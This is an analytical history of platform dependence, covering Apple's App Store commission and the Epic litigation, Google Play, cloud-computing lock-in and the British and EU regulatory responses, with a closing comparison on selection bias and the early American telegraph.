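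Apple could have charged less for these later purchases, since it contributes less to them. Apple staff acknowledged in a 2019–2020 presentation that developers did almost all the work of keeping customers coming back. The trial findings contain no warning from 2009, but a historian would also need to search developer forums and the trade press before assigning grade 1. In 2020, when Epic asked to use its own payment system, an Apple lawyer replied that Apple had "never allowed this".

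Apple's rules for subscriptions met resistance immediately. In February 2011 Apple allowed apps to sell recurring subscriptions for a 30 per cent commission. Publishers could still sell them elsewhere, but they had to offer the same price or better in the app and remove any links to their own shops. The next day Google announced a payment service for publishers that charged 10 per cent. Within days *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department and the FTC were taking an early look at Apple's terms. Apple dropped the price condition in June but kept the ban on links.

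Neither agency brought a case or explained why not, so it is unclear whether they thought they would lose or saw nothing wrong. They would have struggled in court, because Apple sold only a minority of smartphones. But they could have pressed Apple to also drop the ban on links, which would have cost the company little in 2011.

Some evidence suggests that letting apps tell users about cheaper prices elsewhere would have made a difference. Down Dog, a fitness company, sold cheaper subscriptions on its website but could not mention them in its iPhone app. About 90 per cent of its paying Android users bought on the web, compared with 50 per cent of those on iPhones. This is only one company, and its Android and iPhone customers may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

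### Schiller's email

On 28 July 2011 Schiller sent Jobs and Cue a newspaper article about web technology that might threaten the App Store. "Do we think our 70/30 split will last forever?" he asked. He supported the split, but expected that competition from another platform or the web would eventually force Apple to change it. He wanted Apple to make the change from a position of strength. He suggested that once the store was making more than $1 billion a year in profit, Apple might lower its share to 25 or even 20 per cent, if profit stayed at that level. He added that he was not proposing any change yet.

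Gruber (2021), a long-time writer on Apple, published the full email and argues that following it would have prevented many of the later lawsuits, investigations and complaints, though not those about Apple's control over what people can install. Bloomberg's *Apple’s Schiller Floated Cutting App Store Fees a Decade Ago* reports that when the email came out at trial, Apple responded that Schiller had not said whether the store was making $1 billion and that nothing tied the fee to its profit.

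The email is weaker evidence of notice than it first appears. Schiller feared that Apple would have too little power to keep its rate, while developers were at risk from Apple having too much. The email gets grade 5 for the fee because the people who could change it discussed lowering it but did not. It does not establish that any of them saw developers' dependence as a problem. In a 2013 email, Cue came closer to discussing dependence, but he treated it as a goal, recommending discounts on iTunes purchases as a way to "get people hooked to the ecosystem".

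#### What a cut in 2012 would have moved

Apple announced in January 2012 that it had paid developers more than $4 billion since the App Store opened, and a year later that the total had passed $7 billion. So it paid developers about $3 billion in 2012. If that was 70 per cent of sales, customers spent about $4.3 billion.

The table uses estimates of the store's costs in 2012, set at 28 per cent of the commission Apple actually collected, because the store's operating margin was above 72 per cent by fiscal year 2013, according to Apple's documents.

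| 2012, in billions of dollars | At 30% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' spending | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Developers' share | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| Apple's commission | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Cost of running the store | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Store's profit | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The cut would have moved about $430 million to developers, less than 1 per cent of Apple's operating profit that year. It would not have met Schiller's condition, because the store's profit was probably just under $1 billion even at 30 per cent. But Apple reported that customers spent more than $10 billion in the store in 2013. If costs stayed at about 8.4 per cent of sales, a 20 per cent commission would have left a profit of about $1.16 billion. The store therefore probably met Schiller's condition within two and a half years of his email.

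By 2020 the same cut would have cost Apple seventeen times as much as eight years earlier. Bloomberg cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that Apple collected $22 billion in commissions in 2020. At 30 per cent, that implies sales of about $73 billion, so a rate of 20 per cent would have cost Apple $7.3 billion, or roughly 11 per cent of its operating profit.

These figures rest on the assumption that a lower fee would not have changed what people bought. They also don't show who would have benefited. Most of the money would have gone first to large game companies, which would have passed some of it on to their customers. Down Dog passed on its whole saving from web sales. When Epic briefly avoided the 30 per cent commission, it kept 12 percentage points and gave players the other 18.

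### Eight years on who could sue

A group of iPhone owners sued Apple in 2011, claiming that its control of app sales had raised prices. The case, *Apple v. Pepper*, could have tested Apple's power while the store was still fairly small, but the courts took until 2019 to decide whether the owners could sue. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, only direct purchasers can claim damages in federal antitrust cases, and Apple argued that it sold its services to developers, who set their own prices.

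A district court accepted this argument in 2013, an appeals court rejected it in 2017, and the Supreme Court sided with the owners by five votes to four in May 2019. The case had not reached trial by October 2025, when Gonzalez Rogers ended its status as a class action.

Apple might well have won an earlier trial, as it later won most of the case against Epic. But an earlier trial would have made the store's margins and internal emails public several years sooner, when developers and legislators could have used them.

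Apple cut its rate twice before the Epic trial. The first cut, in 2016, halved the commission on subscriptions after their first year, around the time several large companies were removing subscriptions from their iPhone apps. Netflix and Spotify could do this because customers would sign up on the web. Game developers had less bargaining power, since players tend to buy on impulse while playing.

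In late 2020 Apple lowered the rate to 15 per cent for developers earning under $1 million a year. Tim Cook, its chief executive, said the pandemic had prompted the cut but admitted that lawsuits were in the back of his mind. Schiller testified that Epic's suit had helped "get it done". The cut helped many developers but cost Apple little, because they brought in only about 5 per cent of the store's revenue, by Sensor Tower's estimate.

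### *Epic v. Apple*

On 13 August 2020 Epic activated hidden code in *Fortnite* that let iPhone players pay Epic directly. Apple removed the game within hours, and Epic sued the same day. Investors had recently valued Epic at $28.7 billion, so it was not a typical struggling developer. It also paid similar commissions to console makers without suing them.

The result depended heavily on how Judge Gonzalez Rogers defined the market. Epic said the market was the distribution of apps on iPhones and iPads, where Apple has no competitors. Apple said it was all video games, including those on consoles and PCs. She chose mobile game transactions worldwide, because games brought in about 70 per cent of the store's revenue. Apple had over 55 per cent of that market, which she found considerable but not enough to prove a monopoly, partly because new competitors were arriving and partly because Epic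 had built its case around a different market.

To win with its own definition of the market, Epic needed to show that iPhone owners were locked in. It offered an economist's testimony and emails about making Apple's products "sticky", but no survey of users. Apple had surveys suggesting that people stayed because they liked their phones. In one, 64 per cent of iPhone users said they would not switch because they preferred Apple's system.

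This is a reasonable test of whether users are trapped, but it is little help in judging whether developers are. A developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has to accept Apple's terms even if all of them are happy with the phone. The happier they are, the harder it is for a developer to persuade them to buy elsewhere.

Gonzalez Rogers found that the restrictions raised developers' costs and that competition had not set the commission. But under the legal test, Apple could justify the restrictions by showing that they benefited competition or consumers. Epic then had to propose an alternative that would work almost as well without costing much more, and she ruled that it had not. Apple won nine of the ten counts. Epic won the tenth, under California's unfair competition law, and she ordered Apple to let developers throughout the United States point users to other ways of paying. An appeals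 court upheld the outcome in 2023, though it faulted some of her reasoning.

#### Apple's defence

Apple's strongest argument was about security. Software can stop an app from reading data without permission, but it cannot stop a user from granting permission to a fake dating app that holds their photos for ransom. A human reviewer can notice that a simple game has no reason to use the camera. Reviewers also catch scams and copies of popular apps, and customers who trust the store are more willing to try an unknown developer's work.

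Epic answered that Apple could review apps without being their only seller. Apple scans Mac programs for malware and approves them, and developers then distribute them as they please. Gonzalez Rogers found that such a system was "readily achievable" on iPhones. She still ruled for Apple on this point because the Mac system has no human review, and Epic had not explained clearly enough how to add it or how Apple would be paid. Her ruling therefore does not establish that security requires a single store.

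Apple also argued that the commission pays for its investment. It spent $18.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2020, and developers benefit from better chips and cameras as well as from its programming tools. The judge agreed that Apple deserved some payment but found nothing connecting these investments to the 30 per cent rate.

Apple's last argument was that 30 per cent is a normal rate. Steam and the main console makers officially charged it too, but large developers often negotiated discounts. Amazon's app store also officially charged 30 per cent but collected 18.1 per cent on average. Steam's history is especially useful because PC owners can install other stores. When Epic was about to open a PC store with a 12 per cent commission, Steam lowered its rate to 20 per cent for some sales.

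### Google Play as a test

Apple's closed design was probably not the decisive step, because a high commission did not require one. Google's Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's store, and phone makers can include their own stores. Google Play still charged 30 per cent for years and became the main store on Android phones outside China.

In December 2023 a jury decided that Google had reached this position illegally. Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling rival stores and tried to hide this, according to an *Ars Technica* report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). Google did not need to block competitors if it could keep them out of the place users would look first, as it did in search by paying Apple to make it the default.

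Having many app stores does not guarantee a low fee. China, where Google Play does not operate, has dozens of Android stores, but phone makers there have commonly taken half the revenue from games sold through the stores they preinstall.

Even if Apple had allowed other stores in 2008, it might still have charged 30 per cent because its store came with the phone, so the launch terms are rated only "uncertain" for outcome. The ban on links is more likely to have been the decisive step, because it kept customers from comparing prices even when a developer had a cheaper offer.

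Google's openness also made the company easier to sue. To keep rival stores weak, Google needed agreements with other companies, and antitrust law is well suited to challenging such agreements. Apple, by contrast, had built most of its restrictions into its own product and standard contract.

### What has changed since 2021

Apple allowed links to outside payment in the United States in January 2024, but charged 27 per cent on anything a user bought within seven days of following a link. Since processing a card payment costs roughly 3 per cent, most developers would have saved nothing. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

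Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple may recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for supporting links, once the district court approves a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15 per cent for most apps, 10 per cent for subscription renewals and 5 per cent for small developers. Epic maintains that Apple's own figures don't justify any fee.

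The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports Apple's argument that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order, because the 2021 order did not mention commissions. The justices will not decide whether the 27 per cent commission was fair. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links but will have more freedom to charge for them.

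Google has had to make larger changes. In July 2026 it and Epic withdrew a settlement that would have softened the court's order against Google. The economist Nancy Rose had advised the court that the settlement was unlikely to let competitors overcome their disadvantage in users and apps quickly enough. Since 22 July Google has had to carry rival stores inside Google Play in the United States and offer them its catalogue of apps, except those whose developers opt out, according to *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026). Google also opened its store to other payment systems in the United States, Britain and Europe on 30 June, according to *Google will open the Play Store to outside billing on June 30* (Moon, 2026). It had announced in March that its main commission would fall to 20 per cent, plus 5 per cent for developers who use its billing.

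Other governments have written rules rather than relying on lawsuits alone. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple and Google are gatekeepers, companies with special duties because businesses must go through them to reach customers. Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow other app stores, other payment systems and links to outside offers in the EU. The European Commission fined it €500 million in April 2025 for restricting those links. Apple then published new charges that total roughly 10 to 20 per cent of sales made through links.

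In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google strategic market status in mobile platforms, which lets it set rules for how they run those platforms. Its first measures, in early 2026, covered fair review and ranking of apps but not commissions. British courts have put more pressure on the fee. The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that Apple had overcharged, and set a fair commission for distributing apps at 17.5 per cent. In August 2026 Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle a claim by British developers, who had sought more than £1 billion (Blake, 2026, *Google Will Pay UK Developers £260 Million Over Play Store Fees*).

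Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, also requires Apple to allow rival stores and payment systems. Apple responded by charging separately for the store, the payment system and the underlying technology.

| How the customer pays | Main commission |
| --- | --- |
| In an iPhone app, United States | 30%, or 15% for small developers and later years of a subscription |
| Through a link from an iPhone app, United States | 0% until the court approves a rate |
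| Through a link from an iPhone app, EU | Roughly 10–20%, under the terms Apple published in 2025 |
| In an iPhone app with Apple's payment system, Japan | Up to 26% |
| Through a link from an iPhone app, Japan | Up to 15% |
| In an iPhone app from a rival store, Japan | 5% |
| In a Google Play app, United States, Britain and Europe | 20%, plus 5% for Google's billing |

In late 2026, a large American developer using Apple's own payment system still pays the 30% commission that Jobs and Cue chose in 2008. Most of the cheaper options require customers to leave the app, and many customers will not do so unless the developer shares the saving with them.

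## Cloud computing: dependence that grew through procurement and switching costs

Cloud customers depend on their suppliers more deeply than app developers depend on Apple to reach customers, because their own businesses run on the suppliers' machines. Cloud providers rent out computing over the internet. The basic layer, infrastructure as a service, consists of processing, storage and networking. A second layer, platform as a service, adds ready-made tools such as databases for building and running applications. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google.

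Thousands of buyers made most of the important decisions in cloud computing, one contract at a time, whereas a few agencies and executives made them in search and app stores. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the CMA's summary of its inquiry, reports that by 2024 AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the infrastructure market in Britain and the European Economic Area, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. The market shares measure dependence and the switching rate measures difficulty of replacement, which are the two parts of infrastructural power.

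### How a customer gets tied in

A small company that handles bookings for medical clinics might start with free credits from a cloud provider, so its first year of computing would cost almost nothing. At this stage it would rent plain servers, which it could replace with another provider's in a few weeks.

As the company grows, it starts using the provider's own database. This saves it from hiring a database specialist, but its programmers now write code that works only with that database. Their code also comes to depend on the provider's tools for logins, security and monitoring. To leave, the company would have to rewrite and retest much of its software. The French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that such technical barriers were "the most important obstacle" to switching, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.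 OVHcloud would gain from easier switching, but the CMA also found that technical differences deter customers from switching.

Meanwhile, the company's data piles up. Providers let customers upload data for free but have usually charged an egress fee to move it out. AWS has listed storage at roughly 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month and egress at roughly 9 cents per gigabyte for American customers, before volume discounts. At those rates, a company with 100 terabytes would pay $2,300 a month to store it and $9,000 to move it all out once. The $9,000 is probably less than a month's pay for the engineers who would have to rewrite the software.

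Egress fees cost a company more if it wants to use two clouds at once. If it stored its data with one provider and sent the full 100 terabytes to another for analysis every month, it would pay $108,000 a year in egress fees, almost four times its storage bill. Most companies would buy the analysis from the first provider instead.

Next, the provider offers a discount if the company commits to a minimum spend. Say the company expects to spend £1 million a year and commits to £900,000. It can move £100,000 of work to a rival, but if it moves more, it pays the rival for the extra work and still owes the first provider the full £900,000. By now its engineers have years of experience with one provider's system, and it advertises for new staff who know the same system, much as employers once looked for typists trained on QWERTY.

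Leaving a cloud provider would therefore mean changing the software, the data, the contract and the staff's skills. Changing the software may now be getting easier. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree".

The table applies the four tests and the five grades of notice to the main moments.

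| Moment | Who could act | Authority | Instrument | Knowledge | Outcome | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch of AWS, 2006 | Amazon | Passes | Passes | Fails | Uncertain | 1, provisionally |
| Free uploads, 2011 | Amazon | Passes | Passes | Passes | Plausible | 3 |
| "Cloud first" policies, 2010–2013 | US and British governments | Passes | Passes | Passes | Plausible for government, doubtful for the market | 3 |
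| Request to designate cloud providers, 2019 | US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes | Plausible for outages, fails for switching | 4 or 5 |
| Treasury report on cloud, 2023 | US Treasury | Fails | Fails | Passes | Uncertain | 4 |
| Ofcom's referral, 2023 | Ofcom | Passes | Passes | Passes | Modest so far | Saw it and acted |
| Oversight of critical third parties, 2023–2026 | British Treasury and financial regulators | Passes | Passes | Passes | Plausible for outages, fails for switching | Saw it and acted |
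| Voluntary steps, March 2026 | CMA board | Passes | Passes | Passes | Too early to tell | Saw it and chose a milder step |

### The launch of AWS and its first prices

AWS began renting out storage in March 2006 and servers that August. No regulator had a reason to intervene in a new service with hardly any customers. Amazon could have made the service easy to leave, for instance by publishing its interfaces as an open standard. But it did not know whether other businesses would trust an online retailer with their computing, so the launch fails the knowledge test.

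In February 2009, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Above the Clouds*, a widely read report that ranked data lock-in second among ten obstacles to cloud computing. They recommended standard interfaces, so that a customer could run the same software on several clouds. Such standards were technically possible. Many storage companies now accept the same commands as Amazon's storage service, and moving plain files between them is fairly easy.

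AWS made a more important change to its prices in July 2011. It had charged for data transfer in both directions, but now it made uploads free and kept the charge for taking data out. This would obviously attract customers, but it also made joining AWS cheaper than leaving it. By then Amazon had five years of experience and the Berkeley warning was public.

Amazon could have cut both charges instead. Some fee for sending data out was justified, because doing so costs a provider something. But AWS and Microsoft have since agreed to charge British customers no more than cost for moving data between clouds, which suggests that they had been charging more. We don't know whether anyone at Amazon discussed the effect on switching in 2011. The grade of 3 is based only on the public warning, and an internal email discussing that effect could raise it.

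### Cloud first

The US government adopted its "cloud first" policy in December 2010. Each federal agency had three months to choose three services to move to the cloud, a year to move the first, and eighteen months to move the other two. A strategy published in February 2011 estimated that about $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in annual spending on information technology could move to the cloud. Britain followed in May 2013, telling central government departments to consider the cloud before any other option.

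These policies settled whether to adopt cloud computing. The American strategy mentioned portability as something agencies should consider, but all its deadlines were for moving to the cloud. Neither government limited how much of its work a single provider could run, or required every department to test whether it could leave its provider.

Both governments could have put such terms in their contracts, including data in open formats, a cap on egress fees and a priced exit plan. They also had the bargaining power. In 2013 AWS won a CIA contract worth up to $600 million to build a separate cloud for the American intelligence agencies. A company willing to do that for one government customer would probably have discussed its exit terms.

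Officials had a respectable reason for overlooking their growing dependence on cloud providers. In Britain especially, departments were stuck in long contracts with a few large outsourcing firms, and renting computing by the hour looked like a way out. The government also opened an online catalogue in 2012 to help smaller suppliers win work, and kept its contracts short. A short contract leaves a department contractually free to switch providers sooner, but doesn't help it move software that runs on only one provider's system.

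The policies may have had little effect on the wider market. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS appeared to be the largest suppliers to the British public sector, which is consistent with their position among private customers. If procurement had created their lead, they would probably have done noticeably better in the public sector than elsewhere. Stricter terms would have made government less dependent and might have given private customers a model contract to copy, but there is less reason to think they would have changed which two companies led the market.

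### Banks and the fear of a shared failure

Unlike competition agencies, which worry that customers can't leave a provider, financial regulators worry that many banks will fail together if a provider they share fails.

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed that a former Amazon employee had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States from the bank's AWS storage. The following month two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main American financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, to consider designating the leading cloud providers as systemically important. They argued that banks had few substitutes for these providers, which is good evidence that they had noticed dependence as well as poor security.

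The council did not designate the cloud providers, and might have lost in court if it had. The law it would have used covers organisations that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments and other transactions. A cloud provider rents computers to such organisations but doesn't run the systems itself. Bank regulators did have an older power to examine companies that perform services for banks, and Federal Reserve examiners had already visited an AWS site in Virginia that spring. Designation would have brought closer supervision of security and resilience, but would not have made switching cheaper.

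In February 2023 the US Treasury published a report on the financial sector's use of the cloud. The problems it described included the market's concentration and smaller banks' weak position in contract negotiations. The report imposed no new requirements, and the Treasury set up a steering group of officials and executives to work on the problems. The Treasury had no direct power over cloud providers, so this was not a decision point for it. Congress is a better candidate because it could have granted that power.

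#### The British regime

Britain's Parliament did grant it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which let the Treasury designate "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators finished their rules in 2024. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, three years after the Act (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces first CTP designations*, 2026). They covered AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Five more followed in November, including the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

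The EU reached this stage before Britain. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, and that November regulators named 19 technology providers as critical to the financial industry, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

Neither regime is meant to help a bank change providers. Supervisors can make a failure less likely and recovery quicker, but a bank that feels safer with its provider may also have less reason to prepare to leave.

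#### The outage of October 2025

Before Britain had designated any company, an accident showed how much depended on one provider. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and deleted the address record of a widely used database service. Other AWS systems could no longer find the database and began to fail. AWS took about fifteen hours to restore everything.

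The fault affected Snapchat, *Fortnite*, the messaging app Signal and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites that month's outage to show how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers. Renting computers in London did not fully protect customers, because some of AWS's worldwide functions relied on computers in Virginia.

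The outage is strong evidence that many organisations depended on the same supplier, often without their users knowing, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in. Companies that run their own computers also have outages, though usually at different times. To learn whether customers were locked in, one would need to know how many wanted to leave afterwards and how many managed to.

A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools, policing and industry, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). British financial regulators had been overseeing Microsoft for four months by then, but their remit would not have covered most of those users.

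### What the CMA found

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in October 2022. It was concerned about egress fees and technical barriers, among other things, and used its power to refer the market to the CMA on 5 October 2023.

The CMA's inquiry group reported on 31 July 2025 that competition was not working well. British customers had spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. In the platform layer, Microsoft had 20 to 30 per cent of the market and AWS had 10 to 20 per cent. Google had only 5 to 10 per cent in each layer, though its share was growing. Many independent companies sell platform services, but these services have to run on somebody's infrastructure, so the independents put little pressure on the companies that own it.

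The inquiry group had evidence of lock-in besides the switching rate of below 1 per cent, which could also mean that customers were happy. Apple made a similar argument about iPhone owners, and cloud customers did praise the quality and innovation they were getting. But AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which normally attracts competitors. New entrants would have to spend heavily on data centres and could not recover the money if they failed. Many customers also thought that the cost of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefit, which is close to the definition of lock-in.

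The evidence on prices was less conclusive, since some had gone up and others down. The group therefore illustrated the harm rather than estimating it. If prices were 5 per cent above the competitive level, a figure nobody has shown to be right, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

#### Egress fees

The group objected to egress fees because they discourage both switching and the use of several clouds. The fees most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending. The group also argued that the fees weaken competition for existing customers, because a rival has to offer a price low enough to offset the cost of moving and may not try.

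By then, Google, AWS and Microsoft had all started waiving the fee for customers who were leaving. They did so in early 2024, when an EU law, the Data Act, was about to restrict such charges. The waivers covered the $9,000 in the earlier example but left the $108,000 largely unchanged, because a company that uses two clouds at once isn't leaving either.

#### Microsoft's licences

The objection to Microsoft concerned software that it sells to its cloud rivals. Many businesses cannot or will not give up products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, and want to run them in the cloud. If they choose AWS or Google, that provider usually has to pay Microsoft for the software.

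The group found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some products than it charged some of its own cloud customers. For example, if Microsoft charged an Azure customer £80 for a program and charged AWS £100 for it, AWS would have to save £20 on its other costs to match Azure's price. Microsoft also withheld certain products from its rivals, and in most cases customers could not transfer licences they already owned to a rival's cloud.

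Economists call this partial foreclosure, which means making rivals less effective without driving them out. AWS and Google's estimated profit margins on the affected services were consistent with it, although the group acknowledged that margins alone were not conclusive. Customers also used some of the products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds. Some customers may have preferred Azure, but the group thought the difference was so large that Microsoft's licensing must have contributed.

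Unlike the other kinds of dependence in this section, this one can start with a choice made long before AWS existed. A customer may have chosen Windows in the 1990s, and that choice still affects which cloud is cheapest today.

#### What it did not find harmful

The group thought that two of the steps that tied in the imaginary booking company were not harming competition. Free credits might hurt smaller providers that can't match them, but the group did not think they were doing so "at present". It warned that this could change if the credits became larger or covered more.

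It also cleared committed-spend agreements in their current form. These are widespread and influence where customers place their work, but rivals could still compete against them profitably. The group was judging whether equally efficient rivals could win business, and a contract can pass that test while still making it expensive for an individual customer to leave.

The group thought AI had not yet changed competition between cloud providers much, because few customers chose a provider because of its AI services, but it expected AI to matter more later. That forecast will need checking, since companies are again choosing new tools partly for convenience and mostly from suppliers they already have.

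### Britain chooses voluntary steps

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether to give AWS and Microsoft strategic market status in cloud services, the status the agency gave Apple and Google in mobile platforms that October. The group called its recommendations "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the harms it had found.

AWS and Microsoft criticised the decision, as ITPro reported in *‘Misses the mark’*. Amazon said in *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) that it was "disappointed" by the recommendation, given how quickly AI was transforming the sector. The peer Clement-Jones complained in *CMA must act now to fix Britain’s broken cloud market* that seven months had passed since the diagnosis without action.

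The board met on 25 March 2026 and decided not to open a cloud investigation for the time being. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, had recused himself. The board accepted changes offered by the two companies but kept the option of returning to its formal powers. The main changes for British customers are below.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period of free data transfer when switching | Extended from 90 to 180 days | Extended from 60 to 180 days |
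| Fee for moving data while using several clouds | No more than cost | No more than cost, now including its premium network |
| Direct links to rivals' data centres | Google first, Microsoft by summer 2026 | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 |
| Requests from rivals to make services work together | Existing process | New process within six months |

The board was choosing between projects, so it asked where the CMA could have the greatest effect soonest. It also had to consider its resources and a government instruction to support growth. On that basis its choice is defensible, because customers got longer free transfers almost immediately, whereas an investigation would have taken months and binding rules would have come later still.

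But the inquiry group had answered a different question, which was what it would take to fix the market. Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* notes that the companies' steps are non-binding. Both companies promised to write the egress terms into their contracts, which gives customers some protection, but the agency cannot fine either company for failing to build a link on time. Part of the offer also repeated what EU law already required. Microsoft, for instance, had capped its standard fee for moving data between clouds in September 2025, in line with the Data Act.

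The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences. Partly for that reason, it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May.

#### The October review

Six months later the CMA reported progress. AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider and had begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*). In an update of 15 October, Amazon said its link to Azure was still in public preview, though it had expected to offer the link that summer.

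The CMA also wanted customers to be able to manage logins and access across several clouds more easily, and to move whole systems between providers with less work. In November it was still asking developers how they handle both, with replies due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Lower fees do least to remove these technical barriers, which OVHcloud had put first.

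Microsoft welcomed what it described as a finding that its position in the cloud did not warrant designation. That reading is generous, since Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full investigation under review. The agency plans another update in spring 2027. A decision point is missed only once the time to act has passed, so it is too early to call this one missed. The threat of designation seems to have produced most of the changes so far, and it will keep working only while the companies find it credible.

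### The EU designates AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act listed cloud computing from the beginning, but for years no cloud provider became a gatekeeper. The Act presumes that a large company is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood explains that cloud providers sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes their individual users hard to count. For example, a hospital with one contract might have a million patients. The thresholds suit services that people sign up for themselves, so they missed cloud computing, which most people use without knowing it.

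Since 2023, the year Ofcom made its referral, the European Commission had also been able to designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. It did not open investigations into AWS and Azure until 18 November 2025, about four weeks after the AWS outage. It told the companies its preliminary view in June 2026 and designated both on 8 December.

*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives reasons much like the CMA's: AWS and Azure are the largest providers in the EU, many businesses depend on them to reach consumers, and proprietary features make it hard to switch. The European Commission added that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing these advantages. It also said both had held a leading position for "nearly two decades", an exaggeration in Azure's case, since Microsoft began selling it commercially only in 2010.

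Amazon immediately said it would challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*. Microsoft's criticism is reasonable if we look at the worldwide market, where Google holds about 14 per cent, compared with 28 for AWS and 21 for Azure. The case for including Google is weaker in Europe, going by the CMA's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. The Commission can investigate Google later if it keeps growing, but by then customers would already depend on its services.

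The two companies have until June 2027 to comply, and risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they don't. They will have to give users continuous, real-time access to their data in a portable form. They also must not restrict customers from switching between the software services on their clouds, which could help independent companies that compete with the providers' own tools.

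Few of the Act's other duties were written for cloud computing. The Commission is still working on a third investigation, also opened in November 2025, into whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

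## Comparison cases: early action, warnings passed over and false alarms

Search, app stores and cloud computing are poor evidence of how reliable warnings are, because in all three the dependence lasted. Anyone who looks back from a lasting monopoly will nearly always find a person who predicted it, but will miss the similar predictions about companies that later faded.

This is selection bias, an error that comes from choosing cases by how they turned out. The bias can be large. Suppose fifty technology companies grew quickly in the same decade, and ten of them became irreplaceable.

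| | Became irreplaceable | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody gave a warning | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Nobody did | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

People warned about 33 of the 50 companies, and only 9 of those 33 (27 per cent) became irreplaceable. The warnings were still useful, because only 1 of the 17 other companies became irreplaceable. But an official who acted on every warning would have acted unnecessarily 24 times. A historian who studies only the 10 companies that became irreplaceable will miss these false alarms, find warnings about 9 of the 10, and perhaps conclude that warnings are reliable and that officials ignored them.

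The same bias affects judgements about remedies, because a set of cases in which nobody acted cannot show whether acting works. The three histories contain few early interventions, and the clearest of them, the Justice Department's threat to sue over the 2008 deal between Google and Yahoo, did not stop Google's growth.

### The telegraph

The American telegraph also ended in private dominance, so it does little to correct the bias. It is still useful because the government already owned the first line, and a senior official raised the question of power before anyone depended on the telegraph.

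Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build a telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore, which carried its first message in May 1844. In March 1845 Congress put the line under the Postmaster General, Cave Johnson. USPS, the American postal service, dates the start of public service to 1 April. Late that year Morse offered to sell his invention to the government for $100,000.

Johnson warned Congress in his annual reports that leaving an instrument as powerful as the telegraph in private hands without legal control was unsafe. He feared that whoever got news first would use it to speculate at everyone else's expense. But he also advised that the telegraph would not pay. USPS's *Telegraph* (2008), a short history by the service's historian, quotes his doubt that "under any rate of postage" its revenue could cover its costs. The government turned Morse down. Johnson, short of money and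 unsure of getting more from Congress, sold the line in March 1847.

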